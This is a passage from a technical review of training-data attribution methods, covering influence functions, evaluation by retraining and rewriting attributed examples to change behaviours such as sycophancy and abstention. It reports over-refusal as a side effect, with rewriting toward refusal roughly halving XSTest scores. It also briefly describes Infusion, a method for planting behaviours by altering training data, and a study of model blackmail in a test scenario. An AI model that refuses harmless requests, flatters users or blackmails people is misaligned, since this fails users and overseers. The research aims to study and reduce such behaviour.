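Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) introduced the contrast score in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* to find the training data behind false statements in news summaries. They point out that a classifier with two labels doesn't need a contrast, because making one label less likely makes the other more likely. A summary can be wrong in many ways, so making one false summary less likely may only make another false one more likely.

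Ladhak and colleagues tested their method on New York Times articles by removing the training examples it identified as bad and retraining the model. The retrained model invented 70% fewer names of people, compared with a 20% reduction for the best earlier method. They had also replaced the gradient product with short bursts of training and added a classifier trained on the scores, so the contrast doesn't account for all of the improvement.

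The drawback is that someone has to supply the other half of the pair. Ladhak and colleagues used versions of the model's output that people had corrected with as few edits as possible. That works for a wrong name in a summary, but an honest reply to the person with the cat café plan would differ from the fawning one in nearly every sentence, so the contrast would also measure differences in length, tone and subject. Paulo and colleagues' judge-weighted replies are a looser contrast that suits a trait like fawning better, but they need many samples and a judge that can recognise the trait.

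Without a minimal pair, a developer can only rank training examples by their influence on the correct sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues found that this was nearly as precise as using pairs for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but much less precise for reflexives and negative polarity items. A developer without pairs can't run this comparison on a new concept, and so can't tell whether the ranking loses much precision.

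### How many of the top ten have the property

The next table shows precision at 10 for the contrast score, again for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. GradSim compares gradients without correcting for curvature.

| Property | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
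| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, TrackStar had the best precision, at 35% with the general corpus and 26% with Wikipedia, and K-FAC was close behind. Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently the weakest of the three, but on wh-islands it had more than twice TrackStar's precision.

BM25 had a precision of 100% on reflexives, matched the best attribution method on wh-islands and did worse on everything else. Its perfect score on reflexives is little evidence that it can trace grammar, because the filter puts every sentence containing a reflexive pronoun in the split-off set. Subtracting the BM25 score for "herself" from the score for "himself" amounts to searching for sentences containing "himself", all of which count as correct. The pairs for negative polarity items differ in the word "not", so the same subtraction finds negations, most of which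 have no polarity item.

K-FAC relied heavily on shared words as well. Of the sentences it found with a reflexive, 96% contained the same pronoun as the query. For negative polarity items, 79% of its correct results contained the same item as the query. If the model had learned one general rule for reflexives, we might expect sentences with "herself" to support "himself" more often. The contrast may partly explain the matching pronouns, because it rewards sentences that favour one pronoun over another.

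The precision figures also depend on how accurate the filters are. Sindlinger and colleagues checked the wh-island filter by hand on a sample of 100 sentences. Only 62% of the sentences it flagged had the structure, and it missed 38% of the sentences that did. Labelling mistakes alone could therefore raise or lower the precision of a top-ten list by several points.

The rule for deciding which queries the models have passed matters even more. The main results compare the total log-probability of each sentence, which favours shorter ones. Using the average per token instead raises K-FAC's precision from 30% to 46% on reflexives and lowers it from 51% to 28% on negative polarity items, where only eight queries remain. So differences of 10 or 20 points between properties may not mean much, though the gap between existential "there" and reflexives looks real under both rules.

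For reflexives and wh-islands, precision was also only slightly higher on queries that passed the screening than on queries the models hadn't learned. So for these two properties, finding a sentence with the right structure is weak evidence that the model learned the answer from it.

### What fills the other places

Sindlinger and colleagues read K-FAC's other results and found that most were related to the grammar in question. A query like "The boy hurt himself" might return "The boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive but has a pronoun that agrees with "the boy". Queries about negative polarity items returned sentences with a negation but no polarity item, or the reverse. The researchers call these partial cues.

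For the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top ten sentences for each fact contained both of the fact's entities, while 66% contained just one. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a typical result might mention Paris in another context. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these named one of the right entities. A few results expressed the right relation for a different entity, such as the capital of Germany.

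Some of these results are probably errors. The fragments seem to rank highly because Sindlinger and colleagues scale every gradient to the same magnitude, so a name in a three-word fragment counts for more than the same name in a long sentence. The opposite happened in Yu and colleagues' long documents, where dilution hid facts.

Mentions of a single entity are harder to judge. A model trained on many mentions of "France" is more likely to output "France" in answer to any question about countries, including this one. Those sentences raise the probability of the right answer, but they don't teach the model where Paris is. The contrast score can't remove this effect, because the right and wrong sentences differ in exactly that word. Subtracting the same contrast for another city, such as Berlin, should cancel much of it, but Sindlinger and colleagues didn't try this.

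The test is also stricter than the filter. It counts a sentence as a hit only if both entities appear, whereas the filter also removed sentences with only one entity if that entity's name was fairly rare. Some sentences counted as misses are therefore in the set whose removal made the model forget the fact.

### Retraining without the indirect evidence

Retraining without the partial cues, but with the obvious examples left in place, directly tests whether the model learned anything from the cues, which reading them can't show. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP. They trained 270 models, each with 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia.

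Their target has the contrast built in. For each minimal pair, the margin m is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the wrong one, and the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \nabla_\theta \ell = -\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The gradient of m is the difference between the gradients for the two sentences, so attributing m gives a contrast score. The factor σ(−m) gives more weight to pairs on which the model is unsure. A pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5, and a pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05.

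Dai and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank every training sentence by how much it supported each phenomenon. They used hand-written rules to set aside direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the phenomenon itself. They treated the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, as indirect evidence. They then retrained the model without those 60,000 sentences and tested it on minimal pairs they had not used in the ranking. Each retrained model started from the same parameters as the original and was trained on the remaining data in the same order, which limits the noise between runs.

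For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest outside the direct evidence. Where a phenomenon had enough direct evidence, they also tried removing a random 60,000 sentences of that. The table shows accuracy for six of the phenomena, averaged over five starting points:

| Phenomenon | All data | Without random sentences | Without indirect evidence | Without BM25's choices | Without direct evidence |
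|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 96.4% | 96.8% | 92.4% | 96.7% | – |
| Passive verbs | 86.9% | 86.6% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% | 82.4% | – |
| Superlative quantifiers ("at least", "at most") | 74.6% | 72.5% | 40.1% | 74.3% | 71.3% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 59.1% | 62.1% | 33.6% | 60.8% | – |

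Removing the indirect evidence hurt accuracy more than removing random sentences for all 15 phenomena and from all five starting points. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences BM25 ranked highest usually made little difference, so shared vocabulary can't be the main reason the indirect evidence matters. The influential sentences that don't contain the phenomenon therefore do affect the model's grammatical preferences, at least as a group.

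The influential sentences also have fairly specific effects, so they aren't just good training text that every skill depends on. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another phenomenon's. Closely related phenomena were the exception. Agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "those horses", shares 38% of its indirect evidence with the version that has an adjective in between, and removing the evidence for either one lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

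The indirect evidence tends to share structure with the phenomenon. Dai and colleagues split each rule for direct evidence into its structural conditions and measured what share of them a sentence met. In the 11 phenomena where this was informative, the indirect evidence met a median of 4.7 times as many conditions as random sentences did. Its wording was only slightly closer to the test pairs than that of random sentences.

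Some of the evidence classed as indirect was fairly direct. One influential sentence for agreement between determiners and nouns contains "those products", a straightforward example of such agreement. It was classed as indirect because the rule covers only the 450 nouns that BLiMP uses, and "products" isn't one of them. Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample by hand, so they don't know how common such cases are. The rules for several other phenomena have no such word list, and removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy for those too.

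The comparison with direct evidence is also uneven. Removing the indirect evidence did more damage in all five phenomena where Dai and colleagues could compare the two, but they removed the most influential indirect sentences and a random selection of the direct ones. Removing the most influential direct sentences might have done more damage.

After the removal, several accuracies fell well below 50%, the expected score for a model with no preference. On sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", the models chose the correct version in only 6% of pairs, so they had come to favour the wrong one. Dai and colleagues suggest that, for rules the models had barely learned, the removal may only shift preferences for the sentence templates BLiMP uses. The effects on existential "there" and passive verbs are smaller but easier to trust, because the models had learned both well.

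A low precision score can reflect a narrow definition of a hit. Both studies used BLiMP's reflexive pairs. Sindlinger and colleagues counted any sentence with a reflexive pronoun as a hit and found a precision of 30% in the top ten. Dai and colleagues counted as direct evidence only sentences with a relative clause inside the subject, like the test pairs, and these made up 1.4% of the top 100. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has no relative clause, so it would count only in the first study. The models and rankings also differed, but much of the gap must come from the definition, because sentences that meet the narrower one make up only about 0.01% of the corpus.

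A developer tracing sycophancy has to make the same choice. If only flattery counts, cheerful persona dialogues without any flattery are misses, yet they might still teach the model to flatter. Reading the examples can't show whether they do, and a retraining test like this one can show it only for large groups. For two phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed only the top 20,000 indirect sentences, which had about 60% of the effect of removing all 60,000. Influence seems to be concentrated toward the top of the ranking, but even the shorter list is too long to check by hand.

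## Checking whether scores predict retraining

Retraining without one concept's evidence tests an attribution method on that concept alone. To compare how well methods' scores predict retraining in general, researchers usually use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For a given query, LDS is the rank correlation between the summed influence scores of random training subsets and the outputs of models retrained on those subsets. The subsets are all the same size, often half the data. Ideally, researchers train several models with different random seeds on each subset and average their outputs.

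With S<sub>m</sub> as the m-th subset and f̄(S<sub>m</sub>) as the average output of the models trained on it, this is

$$\text{LDS} = \operatorname{rank\,corr}_m\Big(\sum_{z \in S_m} \mathcal{I}_f(z),\; \bar f(S_m)\Big)$$

The reported figure is usually an average over many queries. A score of 1 means the sums rank the subsets in exactly the right order.

The LDS depends only on rank order, so a method can score 1 even if every change it predicts is ten times too large. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC before plotting them because their order of magnitude was wrong. The LDS also can't check whether an example's score should be positive or negative. All the subsets are the same size, so adding 5 to every example's score would raise every sum equally and leave the ranking unchanged. A developer who plans to delete every example with a positive score needs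 other evidence that zero is the right cutoff.

Random subsets also provide little evidence about the effect of removing a whole concept. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 examples includes 1,000 with flattery. A random half will almost always contain between 450 and 550 of them, so the LDS tests whether the scores predict the effect of slightly more or less flattery, while the developer wants to know what happens with none. If 200 examples are enough to teach the model to flatter, the scores could do well on every random subset and still be wrong about complete removal. The experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues are closer to the developer's question because they remove all of a property's examples together.

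### How retraining noise hides a good score

Two models trained on the same data differ if their random seeds differ, because the seed sets things like the initial parameters and the order of the data. No attribution method can predict these differences from the data, so they lower the LDS of even a perfect method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) calculates how much they lower it.

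The signal is the variation between subsets in the output that models would give on average over all possible seeds. The noise is the variation between models trained on the same subset. Averaging over R seeds divides the variance of the noise by R. The remaining noise is unrelated to the influence scores, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs. But it makes the outputs more spread out, and a correlation divides by that spread. The result is

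$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the signal. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations. Rank correlations differed from these by at most about 0.02 in the settings that Vary and colleagues tested.

They estimated λ by training 20 or 40 models on each of several hundred random halves of three datasets. The table gives the median λ over queries and the share of the true correlation that an experiment would show with one or five seeds.

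| Dataset and model | λ | One seed | Five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?), BERT | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |
| WikiText-2 (encyclopedia text), GPT-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |

With one seed per subset, a perfect method would score only about 0.48 on CIFAR-10. Two papers could report quite different scores for the same method just because they used different numbers of seeds. The image models started from random parameters, while BERT and GPT-2 started from pretrained ones, which is probably one reason the image results are so much noisier.

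These figures are for removing half the data, and smaller removals have a weaker signal. If the effects of examples add up, the variance of the signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction removed. Removing 1% instead of half makes this variance about 25 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, λ would then be about 87, and the correlation measured with one seed would be 11% of the true correlation. For removing a single image out of 50,000, λ would be about 43,000, and the measured correlation for a perfect method would be about 0.005.

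Training at least two models per subset makes it possible to estimate the noise and subtract it. Suppose the average of two seeds has a variance of 10 across subsets, and individual models trained on the same subset have a variance of 12. The noise then accounts for 12/2 = 6 of the 10, which leaves a signal of 4. The correction raises a measured correlation of 0.30 to 0.30 × √(10/4), or about 0.47. With it, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed LDS using two to five times fewer training runs. On CIFAR-10, two corrected seeds left less bias than twenty uncorrected ones.

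Using few subsets also biases the LDS toward zero. If the true rank correlation is 0.5 and the data are roughly normal, an LDS computed from ten subsets averages about 0.46. Vary and colleagues use a standard statistical method to correct this bias. On CIFAR-10, corrected estimates from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96.

### The proximal Bregman response

Noise is only part of the problem. As Bae and colleagues found, influence functions match the proximal Bregman response, the existing model's adjustment to a new weight on one example, much better than they match retraining. The response is the solution to

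$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;+\; \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

θ<sup>s</sup> denotes the parameters when training stopped, whether or not they had converged, and ε is the extra weight on the example z. Setting ε to −1/N removes the example. Each D<sub>i</sub> is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the trained model's prediction. For the usual language-model loss, keeping the D<sub>i</sub> small means training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the original text. The last term, the damping, keeps the parameters close to θ<sup>s</sup>.

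At ε = 0 the trained model is already the best solution, even if training did not converge, so the derivation no longer needs to assume convergence. *Steering by Influence* describes the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact influence for this different object, not an approximation to the original one.

Bae and colleagues also measured why this response differs from retraining. Most of the gap arose because retraining, unlike the response, starts from scratch, lets the parameters move freely and keeps fitting the original labels. For most networks, errors from approximations in the calculation, such as treating the response as linear or inverting the curvature matrix approximately, were at least ten times smaller. Retraining from the already trained parameters didn't fix the mismatch. Across five classifiers trained on digits, the rank correlation between influence estimates and the results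 of this retraining ranged from −0.51 to 0.58.

When training has stopped early, much of the change after a restart comes from the extra training, not from the missing example. This was the largest source of mismatch between influence scores and retraining in a small transformer trained on news text. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in such cases, because the extra training is only a nuisance.

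That is a fair argument if the developer wants to edit an existing model. For a sycophantic model, the response function describes what happens when one flattering dialogue is given less weight while the model's predictions on all the other dialogues, including the other flattering ones, stay close to their current values. But the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more examples, so even this response is harder to estimate for a concept with thousands of examples.

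### Predicting a distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the randomness of training as part of what attribution should predict. In this framework, each training run draws one model from a distribution, and changing the data changes that distribution. An example's influence can then be defined as its effect on the average output, on how much the output varies between runs, or on the distribution as a whole.

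The training examples that most affect a model's average prediction can differ from those that most affect how much its predictions vary between training runs. In a small curve-fitting problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted which training images to remove to make a network's output more consistent between runs, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

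The LDS compares only averages, so it would miss effects of this kind. Suppose every training run produces a model that scores 50 out of 100 for sycophancy. After the developer removes some data, half the runs score 20 and the other half score 80. The average is still 50, so by that measure the data had no influence. But the developer now has an even chance of releasing a very sycophantic model.

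Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that influence functions are "not broken, just noisy", despite how poorly they predict the effect of removing single examples. They prove that if the learning rate shrinks suitably and training settles into a local minimum, the effect of an example's weight on the final parameters converges to the influence-function formula, apart from movement along directions where the loss is flat. The proof has further technical conditions, but it allows the loss to have more than one minimum. In a small network trained to predict concrete strength, the correlation between influence estimates and the exact derivative reached about 0.9 late in training.

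The correlation with retraining rises when researchers remove more data and average over more seeds, but it stops well short of 1, so noise can't be the only problem. For GPT-2 on WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues got an LDS of 0.464 from EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models, with half the data removed and five seeds per subset. By their formula, noise lowers the measured correlation there by only about 4%, so correcting for it would give about 0.48. The rest of the shortfall must come from EK-FAC's approximations or from training examples whose effects don't simply add together.

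### How close current methods come

In their paper on *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText. They used 50 test passages and 400 retrained models.

| Method | LDS | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | ±0.005 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | ±0.039 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | ±0.015 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | ±0.015 |

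A correlation of 0.257 means the EK-FAC scores account for only about 7% of the variation in the subsets' ranks. TRAK's correlations are in a similar range. Ilyas and Engstrom report correlations below 0.4 for both TRAK and EK-FAC on an image classifier, GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, and on Gemma-2B neither method did better than guessing.

EK-FAC scored 0.257 here and 0.464 in the experiment by Vary and colleagues. The tests differ, but averaging over ten models probably explains much of the gap. Bae, Lin and colleagues found in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) that averaging scores over ten training runs greatly improved TRAK, influence functions and their own method, SOURCE.

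SOURCE divides a training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the average gradients as constant within each. Where an influence function divides by the curvature κ in some direction, SOURCE multiplies by

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \kappa}}{\kappa}$$

where η is the learning rate and K is the number of steps in the segment. Take a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps. With a curvature of 1, both methods multiply by about 1. With a curvature of 0.001, an undamped influence function multiplies by 1,000 and SOURCE by about 10, because 100 steps can't carry the parameters very far along such a gentle slope. Damping has much the same effect, but researchers normally have to choose its strength by hand, while SOURCE gets it from the length of training.

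SOURCE can also attribute a model's behaviour to an earlier stage of training, by estimating how much of that stage's effect survives the later ones. A developer could use this to trace sycophancy to fine-tuning data after the model has gone through preference training, but Bae, Lin and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers trained on two datasets in turn. SOURCE had the highest LDS in nearly all of their comparisons, on models with up to 120 million parameters. When they removed only one example, the LDS of every method dropped sharply, as the noise formula would predict. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC.

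### What MAGIC's accuracy depends on

MAGIC does so much better partly because its derivative is exact, and partly because the test keeps the original model's random seed, which removes retraining noise. Keeping the seed puts methods designed to predict an average run at a disadvantage, because they don't capture the quirks of one particular run. A near-perfect score therefore shows that MAGIC can predict how this model would have turned out with slightly different data. To predict the result of a new run with a new seed, a developer would have to average MAGIC's scores over several runs.

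MAGIC also needs smooth training, in which a small change to an example's weight has a small and steady effect on the result. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes how to modify them. A simpler fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

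Its accuracy also falls as more data is removed, though how fast depends on the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* repeated the test with 300 retrained models for each removal size. For an image classifier trained from scratch, the LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 at both removal sizes.

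Even this doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for a whole concept. Removing a random 1% of the data takes out about 1% of the flattering examples. If flattery makes up 1% of the data, removing all of it deletes as many examples as the random removal, but their effects all push in a similar direction. The model could therefore move much further from the region where the derivative is accurate.

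MAGIC can score a concept in a single backward pass, because one pass can handle any weighted sum of queries. Each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A developer with 500 fawning replies could combine them into one target, or use a contrast between fawning and honest replies, and get exact scores for that target. Getting separate scores for every reply with little computation is much harder. SPELL, a method from the same paper that estimates 500 sets of scores from 50 passes, had an LDS of 0.34 on the image classifier and 0.39 on the language model.

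Quirke and colleagues used a combined target on a larger model, with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from text related to hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on a biosecurity test. To save memory, they trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a frozen model.

### Runs to do before trusting a score

Quirke and colleagues checked those scores by removing the 10% of tokens with the most influence and retraining. The loss on the biosecurity test rose by 0.062. Because removing any 10% of the training text might raise the loss, they also retrained with a random 10% of tokens removed, and the loss rose by only 0.003. The comparison is between individual models, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary with the seed. The random control also shows only that the scores beat chance, not that they beat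 a search for biology words.

A developer with a list of examples that supposedly cause sycophancy would need to train at least three sets of models: one on all the data, one without the listed examples, and one without a random selection of the same size. Each set needs several seeds. If the sycophancy score has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the difference between two five-model averages has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a drop of less than about 4 points could easily be chance.

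Using the same seeds in every set helps because part of a seed's effect doesn't depend on the data, so it cancels out when the sets are compared. Vary and colleagues relied on this in their GPT-2 experiment.

If the developer also wants an LDS for the method, the noise correction needs at least two seeds per subset, so 32 subsets would take at least 64 training runs. The error bars should come from resampling the retrained models, as Quirke and colleagues did with their 400. Resampling the test prompts instead would make the result look far more certain than it is, because all the prompts share the same models and one unlucky seed can shift the answers to 2,000 prompts at once.

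## Reweighting, removing and rewriting the attributed examples

An influence score gives the effect of a tiny change in one example's weight. After checking a ranking of flattering examples against retraining, a developer who trusts it would naturally delete the top of the list and train again. That deletion, however, takes thousands of examples from full weight to zero at once.

### From one small change to thousands of deletions

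Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well influence functions predict the effect of removing many training examples at once. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. To make the predictions as inaccurate as possible, they built most of the 1,700 groups per dataset from examples that were alike in some way. Even so, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The predictions usually had the right sign but were too small, sometimes by a lot.

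They were too small because of the curvature. An influence function divides by the curvature of the loss on the whole dataset, which includes the curvature that comes from the group itself. Once the group is gone, less data holds the parameters in place. In a model with one parameter, let g be the sum of the group's gradients, H the total curvature and H<sub>W</sub> the part that the group supplies. If a developer deletes a fraction s of the group, the influence function and a more accurate estimate, the one-step Newton approximation, give these changes in the parameter:

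$$\Delta_{\text{influence}} = \frac{s\,g}{H}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{Newton}} = \frac{s\,g}{H - s\,H_W}$$

Koh and colleagues found that the Newton approximation came close to the results of retraining in most of their tests.

Suppose the flattering examples supply 90% of the curvature along the one direction that controls flattery. In units of g/H, the influence function predicts a change of 0.5 from deleting half of them, 0.9 from deleting nine in ten and 1 from deleting them all. The Newton approximation predicts 0.9, 4.7 and 10 for the same deletions, so a filter that misses one flattering example in ten would have less than half the effect of a perfect one, because the model can learn most of what it learned from the whole group from the few that remain.

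Adding up scores also ignores interactions between examples. One dialogue might teach a model to be warm and another might teach it to agree with the user, and perhaps the model learns to flatter only when trained on both. A thousand examples form almost 500,000 pairs, so interactions too weak to notice in any one pair can still matter for the group. Later researchers proposed second-order group influence functions, which *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) mentions as an extension of the basic method.

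Koh and colleagues could not explain why the prediction worked so well on their real datasets. They constructed artificial data on which it had the wrong sign, and they left open whether their findings hold for neural networks.

Deleting examples also changes how a neural network learns from the remaining ones. The cross-entropy gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so the model learns more from tokens it predicts less confidently. Suppose the model would normally learn to predict a fawning phrase with a probability of 0.9, but reaches only 0.6 without the deleted examples. The factor for each remaining instance of the phrase is then 0.4 instead of 0.1, and this fourfold increase makes up for part of the deletion.

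Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They blame errors in approximating the inverse curvature and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, but think the more fundamental cause is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't always change its behaviour. For example, a fawning opening could become twice as likely and still be too rare for tests to detect.

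### Changing the weight of 2.5% of the data

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several interventions on the same attributed examples. Three of the researchers had earlier delayed the formation of induction heads by deleting influential text. For this study, the team fine-tuned four base models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters (two sizes of OLMo 2, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 3 4B) on 64,000 examples from a public instruction-tuning mixture.

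The target behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world. The target quantity was the average log-probability of abstaining replies to 300 such questions. They ranked the training data with EK-FAC and took the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking, or 2.5% of the data.

The top-ranked examples should strengthen abstention. In one, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant explains that it can't give one for a fictional character. The bottom-ranked examples should weaken abstention. In one, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the assistant bluffs.

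Luo and colleagues doubled the weight of the chosen examples or set it to zero, then retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. If the scores were right, doubling the top examples or deleting the bottom ones would make the model abstain more, and the reverse changes would make it abstain less. But the effects were weak, varied during training and were sometimes the opposite of what was expected.

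Stronger interventions didn't help. The researchers tried other weights and changed 1.25% and 5% of the data, but found no steady relationship between the size of the change and its effect. Deleting examples that should have taught the model to abstain sometimes made it abstain more.

### Rewriting the same examples

They then kept the prompts of the same 1,600 examples and replaced the replies. To strengthen abstention, they drew on 80 template replies that decline to answer. To weaken it, they used 20 templates that cheerfully agree to help. This moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models. The table shows abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, after rewriting toward abstention:

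| Model | Data unchanged | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect, unlike reweighting more of them.

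These results don't confirm that the influence scores predict reweighting, because rewriting gives the model new training data. To a first approximation, replacing the reply y to prompt x with a new reply ỹ changes the target by

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\Big[\mathcal{I}_f(x,\tilde y) - \mathcal{I}_f(x,y)\Big]$$

Deleting the example gives only the second term, which is the only term used in the ranking. Suppose an overconfident reply scores −3 and an abstaining reply to the same prompt would score 2. Deleting the overconfident reply raises f by 3/N, and rewriting it as the abstaining one raises f by 5/N. If the original reply instead scores 3 and the new one would score 4, deletion lowers f by 3/N but rewriting raises it by 1/N. So rewriting examples from either end of the ranking can strengthen abstention, even though their original scores have opposite signs.

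The comparison with random examples does show that the ranking identified useful examples to intervene on. It may have done so simply by selecting prompts about things nobody can know. Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect unanswerable questions, and examples from both ends of the ranking scored well above average on it. Training on an abstaining reply to an unanswerable question should carry over to other such questions better than training on an abstaining reply to a coding exercise.

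Choosing the examples with the highest probe scores worked about as well as influence for weakening abstention, but much less well for strengthening it. Many of those examples probably already contained abstaining replies, so rewriting them changed little. On OLMo 2 1B, influence also beat TRAK and several simpler scores based on gradients or loss, as did ranking by the absolute value of the influence score. None of the alternatives was a text search, so BM25 might have found equally good prompts.

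The ranking from OLMo 2 1B also worked for the other three models, usually much better than a random choice. That fits the idea that the ranking mainly picks out relevant prompts, which don't depend much on the model. A developer could also save computation by ranking the data with a small model and rewriting it for a large one.

Rewriting has not always worked. Luo and colleagues describe *Infusion*, a 2026 method that uses influence functions to choose training examples and then alters them to plant a behaviour in the model. It was reliable only for image models, and its effects on language models faded with longer training. Luo and colleagues' training signal was presumably much stronger because they replaced whole replies, whereas Infusion perturbs existing examples.

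Replacing a reply can work where deleting the example fails, even when the examples are chosen without influence scores. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's data. The model often doubted that the year was 2026 when the replies were written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rarely when they came from OLMo's own dataset. The researchers picked out the 734 prompts for which either reply mentioned a date. Using OLMo's replies for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest was enough to prevent the behaviour, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect.

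Google DeepMind's researchers found the same pattern for blackmail in a contrived test scenario, using 540 role-play prompts. They aren't sure why. The remaining Gemini replies may contain milder versions of the behaviour, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is supposed to be. In either case, the model can still pick up the behaviour from the remaining data after examples are deleted, whereas rewritten examples train it against the behaviour.

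In preference training, a developer can get a similar effect by swapping the labels on a pair, so that the model learns to prefer the reply it would have learned to avoid. Goodfire tried this on the 30,000 pairs that its probe ranked highest for harmful compliance, as an alternative to removing them. Swapping the pairs selected with the probe again reduced harmful replies more than swapping those selected with a gradient method or a language-model judge.

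### What else the rewriting changed

Most of the 300 questions used to measure abstention either had no known answer or rested on a false premise. The rewritten examples raised abstention most on these two kinds of question, and much less on subjective questions and questions that left out necessary context. For missing context, random rewriting often had a larger effect than influence-guided rewriting. The intervention's effect therefore differed between fairly similar reasons for abstaining, which is more evidence of isolation than most filtering experiments provide.

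Luo and colleagues tested general ability only in OLMo 2 1B, where it hardly changed. The model's score on grade-school maths fell from 38.7% to 36.2% when they rewrote top-ranked examples toward abstention, but rewriting random examples lowered it to 35.5%. Scores on three other benchmarks changed by about two points at most.

However, the models also declined more questions they should have answered. Qwen3.5-2B's recall rose from 47.5% to 63.2%, but its precision, the share of its abstentions that were justified, fell from 74.6% to 63.8%. By those figures, correct abstentions rose by a third and mistaken ones roughly doubled.

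The side effects were larger when the researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B with refusal of harmful requests as the target. The table gives some of the results, and higher scores are meant to be better throughout. The first two tests measure how safely a model handles harmful requests. XSTest checks for exaggerated caution, such as refusing a harmless request because it sounds dangerous.

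| Change to the data | Examples changed | WildJailbreak, harmful requests | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Top-ranked | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Bottom-ranked | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
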